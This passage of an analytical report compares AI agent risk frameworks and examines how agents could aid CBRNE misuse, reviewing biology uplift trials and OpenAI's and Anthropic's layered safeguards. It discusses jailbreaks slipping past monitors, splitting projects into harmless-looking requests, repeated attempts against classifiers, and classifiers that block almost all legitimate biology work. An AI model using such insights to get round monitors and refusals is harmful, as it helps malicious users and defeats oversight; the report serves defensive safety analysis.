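4. Check every tool call against the policies, and allow it, block it or send it to a person.

Their example is a diagnostic agent in a hospital. It can read patient records but not change them, and the software blocks queries about patients not assigned to the clinician making the request. Any recommendation to change a treatment plan goes to a clinician first. Before deployment, the hospital would test the agent on a bank of scenarios and combine the results, such as how quickly the safeguards detect a problem, into a "Risk Coverage Score".

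Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises the Berkeley profile for tying human checkpoints to thresholds, such as the number of calls to other software or the time an agent has spent unsupervised. By the time an agent reaches the threshold, it may already have made the decisions that matter. Similarly, shutting down one agent does not stop others to which it has delegated work. The paper recommends approval before each sensitive action and several layers of containment.

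The critique comes from someone promoting a rival catalogue of 48 controls. Its first objection is too strong because, according to PPC Land, the profile also requires human approval for all external communication and checks on an agent's plan before it acts. The objection about delegated work is harder to answer, though it is weaker for a single agent with no helpers, as in many simple deployments.

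### The frameworks side by side

In this table, "by implication" means that a reviewer could reach the hazard from the framework's categories, though the categories don't name it.

| Framework | Unit of analysis | What triggers a control | Intended user | CBRNE misuse | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore framework (IMDA) | Components and context of use | Impact and likelihood factors; high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Organisations that deploy agents | Not in its types of harm | Named in an example: a wrong medical appointment |
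| Berkeley profile | Autonomy level and risk category | High autonomy; a crossed threshold; a high-priority risk | Developers, vendors, buyers and users | Named | Named: over-reliance and manipulation |
| Agentic Top 10 (OWASP) | Type of threat | A threat that applies to the agent | Builders, defenders and decision-makers | Not among the ten threats | By implication: exploitation of trust |
| MAESTRO | Layer of the system | A threat within or between layers | Security engineers, researchers and developers | Not among the layers | By implication: attacks on agents that act for users |
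| Dimensional governance | Relationship between people and AI | Movement towards a threshold | Policymakers | Not among the dimensions | By implication: loss of human authority |
| AGENTSAFE | Capability | A mapped risk; an action in a "danger class" | Teams that build and run agents | By implication, through the MIT repository | Named in examples: unsafe treatment and false drug reports |

A careful reviewer using AGENTSAFE could find CBRNE misuse through the MIT repository, which includes weapon development among its categories and separates intentional from unintentional harm. But all six rows of AGENTSAFE's example, a hospital register by Khan and colleagues, describe errors, leaks or attacks on the agent, so a team that copied the example would not think of a malicious user.

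### One agent, two results

Suppose a consultancy gives its staff a single agent, without long-term memory, that searches the web, runs code to analyse what it finds, and emails reports to clients. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, write that developers already run agents with these abilities in production, often without a threat model.

The OWASP list and the Berkeley profile make a useful contrast, since one starts from attacks and the other covers a wide range of harms. Matching their recommended measures to five possible events gives the following:

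| Event | Agentic Top 10 | Berkeley profile |
|---|---|---|
| A web page contains hidden instructions | Filter inputs; limit the agent's tools | Test resistance to injection; add fixed protections outside the model |
| The agent's code damages company files | Run code in a sandbox; approve each action | Run code in a sandbox; grant only necessary access |
| The agent emails a client the wrong file | No clear threat, though approval of each action would help | Require human approval for external messages |
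| A consultant relies on a false finding | Covered if an attacker planted it | Monitor for over-reliance; require review of high-risk actions |
| A consultant seeks help with a biological weapon | No control | Remove dangerous data from training; train the model to refuse; filter outputs with classifiers |

OWASP's approach gives engineers more specific guidance than the Berkeley profile on the hidden instructions and the damaged files. Sotiropoulos recommends credentials tied to one workflow, tools fixed at verified versions, and rate limits that contain the damage if an attack succeeds. The Berkeley profile states aims more often than the mechanisms for achieving them, which is also Stanford Law School's main complaint.

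The attack-based list covers the consultant's own conduct least well. OWASP's separate 2025 list for language model applications covers some of what it misses. That list includes misinformation, which covers a false finding that nobody planted. It also includes direct prompt injection, in which the user's input overrides the system's instructions. This category could include a jailbreak, but not a case where the consultant simply asks and the model answers.

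The Berkeley profile does name the hazard, but the consultancy can't carry out most of what the profile prescribes. Only the model's developer can remove data from the original training set, and a customer of a commercial model usually has little say in how the developer trains it to refuse. The consultancy could add its own classifier and, as the profile advises, test whether an agent can carry out dangerous actions, including by combining abilities that seem harmless separately. However, the profile acknowledges that such testing takes considerable expertise and resources, which a consultancy is unlikely to have.

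### Why security frameworks look for outsiders

IMDA describes threat modelling as a systematic search for ways an attacker could compromise a system. This requires some idea of what an uncompromised system does. An uncompromised agent can naturally be understood as one that does what its user asked, within the limits its owner set. Sotiropoulos accordingly describes goal hijacking as steering an agent "toward someone else's objectives".

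The methods rely on the same assumption. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through an agent's workflows. This works well for a malicious web page, but an analyst who treats the user's request as trusted will never trace that request. Khan and colleagues propose a monitor that compares an agent's current goals with its declared objectives and stops it if they diverge. An agent that faithfully pursues its declared objective passes this check, even if the objective is malicious or a cover story.

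Security teams have experience with hostile insiders, such as employees who steal data. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* applies the idea of an insider threat to a compromised agent, which has legitimate credentials but works at machine speed. Even a conventional insider programme would fit CBRNE misuse imperfectly, because it looks for damage to the employer, who may lose no data or money and have no system failures.

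Sotiropoulos and colleagues also designed their ten entries to respond to past incidents, and the incidents they cite include leaked data, poisoned memory and a deleted database. This is a sensible way to rank common threats, but, like the ARC register's evidence rule, it gives little weight to a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

IMDA's framework treats users mainly as people who need information and training. Their responsibilities include "ethical and responsible usage" of agents and reporting faults promptly. This approach suits most employees but does not protect against someone who intends harm.

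### Should a deployer's framework cover CBRNE misuse?

There is a good argument for leaving CBRNE misuse off OWASP's list. A firm that deploys an agent controls the agent's permissions but can't change what the model knows. Few of security engineers' usual tools would help against this kind of misuse. Developers' own policies and the EU's Code of Practice already address the developer's part. A list of ten threats is also useful partly because it is short.

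This argument is strongest for a company whose known employees use a commercial model for office work. It is weaker when the agent is open to the public, when it runs on a downloaded model, or when the company connects it to specialised scientific tools, which add to what the model can offer. In these cases the company makes choices that affect the risk, including which model to use, who gets access and whether anyone reads the logs.

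Even where the developer does most of the safeguarding, someone has to check it. The Berkeley profile assigns part of this checking to buyers, who should put safeguards specific to agents in their procurement contracts. IMDA already advises organisations to settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts with model developers, and to reconsider a deployment if there are gaps. Adding protection against deliberate misuse to those terms would be a small change.

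## Which parts of an agent matter for CBRNE misuse?

To choose sensible safeguards against CBRNE misuse, a company needs to know which parts of its agent could give a malicious person real help. The most obvious is the model's knowledge, but an agent can also plan long tasks, search the web, run code, operate scientific software and sometimes control laboratory robots, and each of these abilities could help at a different stage. Researchers have tested this in some detail for biological misuse.

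### From a capable model to an attack

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps how six kinds of catastrophe could develop step by step. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, the pathway has three elements:

- Hazard: a model with dangerous capabilities in one of these fields.
- Event: someone releases a harmful substance or organism.
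- Consequence: mass injury and loss of life.

"Hazard" here means the source of harm, whereas the ARC Framework uses it for the harmful result. Chin treats the model's capabilities as the source because they have both good and bad uses and lead to harm only if a malicious person exploits them.

Chin traces the steps from an AI tool's release to harm for biology only. A developer releases a biological design tool, an AI model trained on biological data that helps design proteins or organisms. A malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release a biological agent, and people fall ill. Controls can come early in this chain, by limiting what the tool can do, or late, by making a pandemic less likely or less severe.

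Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions. CBRN misuse is intentional, and the model contributes to harm by succeeding at its task. It is also linear, meaning that one step leads to the next. This helps defenders, because an attacker has to complete every stage and a control at any stage could stop the attack. Chin classifies the reach of CBRN misuse as "internalized", meaning that the consequences mainly affect those directly involved in the activity. This seems wrong, because the victims of an attack have no part in it, and "externalized" would fit better.

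If the chain has four stages, an agent's parts fall roughly as follows:

| Stage | Parts of an agent that could help | What the person still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The model's knowledge; planning over long tasks; web search; code; design tools | Enough understanding to notice bad advice |
| Acquisition | Web search; the ability to place orders | Money, facilities and suppliers willing to sell |
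| Production | Advice when an experiment fails; control of an automated laboratory | Equipment, materials and practical skill |
| Use | The model's general knowledge and planning | A physical means of causing harm |

Chin's historical example is the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had expert knowledge and access to sophisticated equipment. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that few people have both such skills and the wish to kill. The worry is that AI could supply the missing skills, though the intent still has to come from a person. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

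### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the production stage directly. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. About half of the participants were studying or had studied biological subjects. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers. The other 76 people had only the internet.

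For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The people who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

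| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure, but they seemed to help with parts of the work. The group with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

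The main result is very imprecise. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that so few people completed all three tasks that one or two lucky participants could noticeably change the comparison. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the observed rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

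The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they devised afterwards. It estimates that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 30% of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, this implies that about 43% would succeed with AI, with an interval from 22% to 79%. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with no benefit. A very large benefit for novices using mid-2025 models looks unlikely.

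That conclusion covers only a small part of the table of stages. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, so the trial left out acquisition, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. Participants asked models for advice rather than handing work to an agent with scientific tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst case, or what happens when developers build tools on top of the models. The models tested are also no longer the newest. One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

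### Do computer-based tests predict real uplift?

Tests that people complete at a desk show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight task sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four task sets where the two groups could be compared. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information from the models despite their safeguards.

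The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a similar result for written laboratory instructions. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that used only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

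Sceptics think such results reveal little about weapons. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that AI helps with research and planning but argues that most of the difficult steps are physical and depend on equipment and on skills learned by practice. The steps also have to succeed in sequence, and seven steps with a 50% chance each give a total chance below 1%. Hong and colleagues add that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer. In their trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

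By contrast, the METR post argues that laboratory trials can underestimate the risk, because participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well and useful tools may appear only months after a model's release. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can help diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and recent models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. An agent that needs less direction from its user might close some of the gap between novices with AI and models alone, though neither study tested that.

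In Olvera's arithmetic, the total chance of success also depends on how many steps AI improves. If AI made one of the seven steps certain to succeed, the total would only double, from 0.8% to 1.6%. If it raised every step from 50% to 70%, the total would rise about tenfold, from 0.8% to 8.2%. Web search might help with only one or two steps, but good troubleshooting advice could help with nearly all of them.

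Much of the disagreement is about why the novices failed. Better models will probably help if the novices failed because of bad advice from the models, but may not help much if they lacked practical skill. There is some evidence that bad advice was the cause. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues report that models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Novices also did better than planned at growing cells, even without AI, although experts had expected that task to depend heavily on practical skill.

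Findings also conflict on whether novices who use a model more are more likely to succeed. UK AISI reports that they were in its internal studies of difficult laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells. UK AISI's trends report does not give the sizes or designs of its studies, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the models, the tasks or the participants.

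Computer-based tests mostly measure planning, so they are reasonable evidence about it. They are poor evidence about how much more often people succeed in a laboratory with AI help, where the one large trial found a far smaller effect. But that trial's result is a poor guide to later models, especially if the effect was small largely because the AI gave bad advice.

A newer trial does little to settle this. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how well the developer's model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. The trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and the participants did no laboratory work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

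It may also be better to study people with more training than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology could benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The METR post calls for trials with teams of experts, which would be harder to run, partly because success at new research is difficult to define.

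### What search, code and design tools add

The cleanest way to measure a tool's contribution is to test the same model with and without it. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models and six biological design tools. It asked the models for single changes to proteins in 30 hazardous scenarios and scored their answers against existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make anything dangerous.

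Without tools, 21.4% of the models' first designs fell in the most hazardous tenth of the measured changes, compared with about 10% expected from random choice. With tools and up to four rounds of revision, the share rose to 23.5%. Wang and colleagues also report that the average risk score rose from 0.359 to 0.475, in units of standard deviations, and conclude that the tools significantly amplify the risk. However, tools raised the share of highly hazardous designs by about two percentage points, while the models alone were 11 points above chance.

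Even this small gain may not come entirely from the tools, because the models also had more chances to revise their answers. Wang and colleagues tested a version with the same number of rounds and no tools, but the results were too noisy to separate the two effects. On the other hand, they set the models' reasoning effort low wherever they could, which may have made the agents less skilful with the tools. The task also involved only a single change to a protein, which is far less than making a weapon would require.

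Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, looked at which parts of design work an agent can do. They divided a protein design project into a planning task and eight further steps, and gave agents the software and web access for each. Seven of the 15 models refused every task. The two strongest of the others compare with 11 human experts as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

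| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a plan | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Produce designs with a specialised tool | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Choose the best designs from another tool's results | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Decide on a design strategy | 0.20 | 0.30 | Not tested |

The agents operated the software well but were bad at deciding what to do with it. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the success rate for the whole project by multiplying the rates of perfect scores on its eight steps. This gives under 3% for Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because it had a perfect strategy in only three of ten runs and did no better at identifying which features of the protein to preserve. An expert who handled those two steps for the agent could succeed much more often, so the agent's value to a malicious person depends on what that person already knows.

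The refusals are encouraging, but they mean the test can't measure what those seven models can do. All seven came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and most were newer than Claude Sonnet 4. Someone who got past their safeguards might find them more capable than the table suggests.

General-purpose tools matter too. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models code execution, biology software and, for two of the three tasks, web search. Every model beat the median human expert on all three tasks, although the experts had at most five hours per task and averaged 0.20 to 0.33 out of 1. The agents did best where published instructions exist and worst where they had to invent an approach. UK AISI similarly reported in 2025 that agents with search could find the genetic sequences for a design without being told where to look, but struggled to complete the design from start to finish.

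Both these evaluations gave every model the tools, so they measure the whole agent and can't isolate what search or code contributed. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, improving the instructions, tools and structure around a single model raised its success rate by nearly ten percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much the surrounding software can matter. As with OpenAI's Operator, a low score may therefore partly reflect poor tools.

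Adding tools can also weaken a model's refusals. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that the software around a model can lead it to give help it would otherwise restrict, and cites tests of agents built for biological research. So a developer that tests refusals only in a chat window doesn't learn whether the agent its customers run will refuse the same requests.

### Who supplies the design tools

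The most capable biological design tools may come from outside the companies that build the largest language models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that relatively small models trained on high-quality biological data can produce new designs. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to compose complete genomes for viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*, and 16 of the designs worked. This research was legitimate, but safeguards in a general-purpose model aren't enough to prevent misuse, because an agent may call a design tool from a supplier that has none.

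*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of proposals for limits on dangerous capabilities, notes that NIST and the UK's technology department both recommend investigating how frontier models interact with specialised tools. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of refusals in biology, describes one method for evaluating the tools themselves. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND, assesses each tool by its capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity.

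An index like this would help fill the gap in the ARC register, which doesn't separate biological design tools from other software connections. A deployer could use the index to decide which tools to restrict to vetted users. But it can't show what happens when a language model operates the tool, so it complements tests like those of Wang and Cai and their colleagues.

### Automated laboratories and ordering

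Laboratory robots are the part of an agent most likely to reduce the need for practical skill. Liu and colleagues tested this on a physical robot with o4-mini-high, a 2025 OpenAI model, which wrote the program for joining pieces of harmless DNA from a commercial kit. A human assistant prepared the robot, sent the model photographs of the equipment and passed on error messages until the program ran. All three experiments succeeded.

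OpenAI's GPT-5 has worked at a much larger scale, running 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cutting the cost of making a target protein by 40%, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. These were legitimate experiments at a well-equipped facility, and they show that a model can direct a great deal of physical work once someone connects it to the right machines.

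Robots replace some manual skill, but someone has to buy, stock and maintain them, so users depend on the owner. A commercial laboratory can check its customers and refuse suspicious work, which gives the tool supplier control that it wouldn't have over someone working by hand. This protection is weaker if the malicious person works at the laboratory or owns a robot, such as the low-cost type that Liu and colleagues used.

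The ability to place orders probably matters less and adds little to the risk of biological misuse. A person can already order materials without an agent, and a supplier that screens DNA orders can check an agent's orders the same way it checks a person's. An agent might find suppliers faster or send more enquiries, but none of the studies above measured how much this helps.

### Five hazards, five different barriers

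Chin, like most of the literature, groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, and notes that the group sometimes includes explosives. But the same agent could be a serious concern for one of these threats and almost irrelevant to another, depending on whether the main obstacle is knowledge or material.

Biology is unusual because organisms reproduce, so a very small amount of material could in principle cause widespread harm. Knowledge and skill, the two things an agent might supply, therefore make up a larger share of the difficulty.

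UK AISI has published some results for chemistry, though they are about general science and not weapons. It asked models more than 280 open-ended questions, on which experts averaged 48%. By 2025, models were well ahead of experts in biology and quickly catching up in chemistry. On a subset of questions about troubleshooting failed chemistry experiments, experts averaged 38%, and every frontier model tested could outperform them. These scores suggest that models could help with planning and production. But chemicals don't multiply, so a larger attack needs more material, and buying it gives suppliers and the authorities more opportunities to notice.

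The studies above did not test radiological, nuclear or explosive misuse, so this section assesses these three by what each would require. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take an industrial programme to make and which states guard closely. Advice does not remove that barrier for an individual or a small group. Radiological misuse needs a strong radioactive source, and most of these are in licensed hospitals, factories and research centres. Information and ingredients for explosives have long been easier to get, so an agent may add less to what a person could already find, but explosive attacks are also more common and need fewer resources.

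| Hazard | Likely main barrier | Part of an agent that matters most | What the studies above tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Materials in quantity; safe production | The model's knowledge and troubleshooting | General chemistry questions |
| Biological | Knowledge and practical skill | The model's knowledge; design tools; robots | Planning, design, laboratory work |
| Radiological | A strong radioactive source | Probably none by a large margin | Nothing |
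| Nuclear | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Engineering knowledge, mainly for states | Nothing |
| Explosive | Varies; often intent and secrecy | The model's knowledge | Nothing |

A single "CBRNE" rating for an agent would hide these differences. For a research agent with access to biological design software, the deployer should look first at the model, the design tool and the people who can use them. For nuclear and radiological threats, guarding the material probably reduces the risk more than any change to the agent.

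## Which safeguards act on which part of the agent?

Safeguards against CBRNE misuse can act before anyone uses the model, while it is answering, after the conversation ends, or outside the AI system. Each covers only part of what a malicious person does, so developers use several together. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is a useful historical case because the company described most of these types of safeguards for one product and published measurements for some of them.

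In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which combined web browsing with a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But it treated the agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, because the company's earlier models were already close to that threshold and each new one was slightly better.

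OpenAI expected a malicious user to need the agent's help repeatedly over weeks or months. Working with outside experts, it mapped the steps such a person would take and looked for those that nobody can skip and where AI could help most. It then sorted biological content into three classes:

- Weaponisation: help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading checks on DNA orders.
- High-risk dual use: help that would enable someone to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is to make a vaccine.
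- Low-risk dual use: general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI used these classes to train the model, build its monitors and find accounts for review. This keeps the layers consistent, but a mistake in the classes can weaken all of them at once. OpenAI lists grey areas in the classes among the remaining risks, but believes its policy is more likely to block too much than too little.

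### What the model learns

The earliest safeguard acts on the model's knowledge. The Berkeley profile recommends that developers search the training text for hazardous material and remove it before training. A jailbreak then can't extract that material, because the model never learned it.

Filtering has a serious weakness, though, if the agent can search the web, because the agent may find the missing material and read it in its prompt, where the training filter has no effect. A filter that judges documents one at a time may also leave in many individually harmless documents from which a capable model can work out what was removed. If the filter is too broad, the model loses knowledge of biology that doctors and researchers need, and the developer can't easily restore it without more training.

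Refusal training acts on the model's behaviour instead. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all weaponisation requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, although it could still answer in general terms. OpenAI then tested the training on its own, without the other layers:

| Test prompts | o4-mini: safe responses | ChatGPT agent: safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts from testers with relevant PhDs | 77.9% | 87.9% |
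| Hard prompts resembling real traffic | 90.5% | 96.9% |

OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts, and the agent would fail much less often in ordinary use. But a malicious user would also choose difficult prompts, so the 12.1% failure rate on the first set is more relevant to malicious use.

GPT-5, released the following month, used a newer method that OpenAI calls "safe-completions". It trains the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. This suits dual-use questions, where a general explanation is often harmless but detailed instructions may be harmful.

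No matter how the developer trains it, the model can judge a request only from what is in its prompt. It can't check whether a user who claims to work on vaccines really does, or see what the same person asked from another account.

### Classifiers and monitors

Classifiers act on the model's input and output text. They can stop a dangerous answer even after a jailbreak has caused the model to write it. They are also easier to update than the model. OpenAI invited selected researchers to submit jailbreaks for a reward, so that it could patch its safeguards after release.

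ChatGPT agent had two tiers of automated checks. A fast classifier decided whether content was about biology. If it was, a slower reasoning model decided which of the three classes it belonged to and whether the user could safely see it. The checks covered all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to external tools and final answers. Checking tool calls matters because an agent's searches can reveal a dangerous project long before the agent writes an answer.

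OpenAI reported each tier's recall, the share of relevant content it catches, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Tier | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Anything about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponisation or high-risk dual use | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The monitor's test was much harder than the classifier's, which resembled ordinary traffic. It included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor, so the monitor's recall on ordinary traffic may well be higher than its test result. OpenAI chose to favour recall over precision and accepted that it would block some safe uses.

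Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of how often unsafe answers would reach the user. If the errors were independent, the two tiers would catch 96.0% × 83.8%, or about 80%, of dangerous content. The model's own training fails on 12.1% of the hardest prompts, and the tiers would miss about a fifth of those failures, so unsafe answers would reach the user on about 2.4% of those prompts. The true figure could be quite different, because OpenAI measured each layer on different prompts. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since the monitor is itself a language model and a trick that works on the agent may also work on the monitor.

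The first tier checked only whether content was about biology. A request purely about chemistry would not reach the second tier, leaving only refusal training and OpenAI's general enforcement to address it. OpenAI prioritized biology because it considers the potential harm greater. The classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, cover both biology and chemistry, according to The Decoder. Neither description mentions nuclear or radiological misuse.

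A monitor that checks the whole conversation, or the full sequence of tool calls, is more likely to catch a project split into harmless-looking requests than one that checks each message separately. For example, it could flag a series of routine searches, downloads and calculations that together serve a worrying goal. But it costs more to run, and it still misses what the user does in other sessions or with other companies' models.

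OpenAI recognised that users might gather harmful information bit by bit across sessions, but considered the risk low. Its evidence was a test in which people without a biology background answered two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one with only ordinary resources such as search engines. On one topic, average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. This is reasonable evidence that the agent gave novices no large, immediate advantage, but it is little guide to what a patient user could do, since OpenAI's own threat model involves a project of weeks or months.

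### What the 2026 models add

More recent systems add to this layered design. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, has a new layer of classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue. In principle, this can catch a dangerous answer before the user sees it, even if the wording looks harmless.

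In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. This would be an advance, because a stricter safeguard usually blocks more harmless requests along with the harmful ones. But the claim covers harmful requests in general, so it can't be compared directly with ChatGPT agent's recall figures for biology.

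Anthropic defines its products partly by their safeguards. Its *System Card* (September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is available to everyone and has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company trains Fable's classifiers on examples produced from a "constitution", a set of rules it writes for what to allow and what to block. When a classifier detects a restricted request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. A person who triggers a false alarm therefore still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

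Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it introduced a retrained classifier that reduced these "fallbacks" in biology by about 85% in its tests. R&D World points out that Anthropic published neither the absolute false-positive rate nor the composition of the test set. An 85% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 3% or from 1% to 0.15%, which would affect users very differently. Anthropic also reports that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, which is less informative than a recall figure.

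Fallbacks suit a chat window better than an automated agent. The Decoder reports that when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's programming interface blocked restricted requests by default instead of passing them to a fallback. An agent that makes hundreds of calls could stop mid-task if one harmless request is blocked by mistake, unless its builder has planned for this.

### Ten malicious conversations in ten million

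Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when malicious users are rare. As an illustration, suppose an agent has 10 million conversations and 10 of them are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- True alarms: 99% × 10 = about 10.
- False alarms: 0.1% × 9,999,990 = about 10,000.

A reviewer has to stay alert through roughly 1,000 false alarms for each real one. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the alarms will take about 1,670 hours, or nearly 42 working weeks for one person.

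Raising recall from 99% to 100% would hardly change this, since it would add a tenth of a true alarm on average, whereas reducing the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false alarms. A second check could also help. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, reviewers would have about nine real cases among 509 alarms, or 85 hours of work. The remaining false alarms are likely to be the most difficult ones, such as legitimate research on dangerous viruses.

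The 64.7% precision that OpenAI reported for its monitor is far higher than one in 1,000, partly because its test set contained a much larger share of relevant cases than ordinary traffic does. More importantly, the monitor classifies requests by content rather than by malicious intent. If a vaccine researcher asks for detailed help with a virus, the monitor is correct to classify the request as high-risk, even though a reviewer looking for terrorists would consider it a false alarm. Even a perfect content classifier would therefore block that researcher.

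The response to suspected misuse should match the strength of the evidence. Sending a request to a weaker model does little harm and can be reversed, so a developer can do it automatically and tolerate many mistakes. A ban or a report to the police can seriously harm an innocent person, so it should require more evidence and a human decision.

### Accounts and bans

Account-level detection acts on the user. OpenAI scanned conversations with ChatGPT agent for signs of misuse and used automated systems and experts on biological threats to decide whom to ban. It also tried to stop people from returning under new accounts and reserved the right to notify the police in extreme cases.

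Bans matter because a malicious user can keep trying. If each hard prompt has a 2.4% chance of getting an unsafe answer, which is a rough estimate, 100 independent attempts would have a 91% chance of getting at least one. If OpenAI banned the account after ten attempts, the chance would fall to 21%. One unsafe answer is still far from enough to build a weapon, since the person would need useful help with many different steps.

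Looking at whole accounts also removes many false alarms. Suppose the 10 million conversations in the example come from 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each. If false alarms were random, we would expect fewer than one innocent account to have three or more, so a malicious user responsible for all ten bad conversations would be easy to notice. But false alarms fall mostly on people who work with viruses and toxins. If 1,000 biologists had ten false alarms each, each would look just like the malicious user.

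OpenAI tested its enforcement on two days of traffic from the experts it had hired to attack the agent. Every tester active on those days entered the queue for high-risk review, and staff banned them all. The result is encouraging, but these testers were trying to get as much dangerous content as possible in a short time, and someone who asked one careful question a week would be harder to find.

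Anthropic's September 2026 threat report suggests that people seeking this kind of help usually ask careful questions. In *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026), Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, says users rarely ask outright for a biological weapon. The danger comes from a series of small, specialised requests. In one of the report's five biological cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu.
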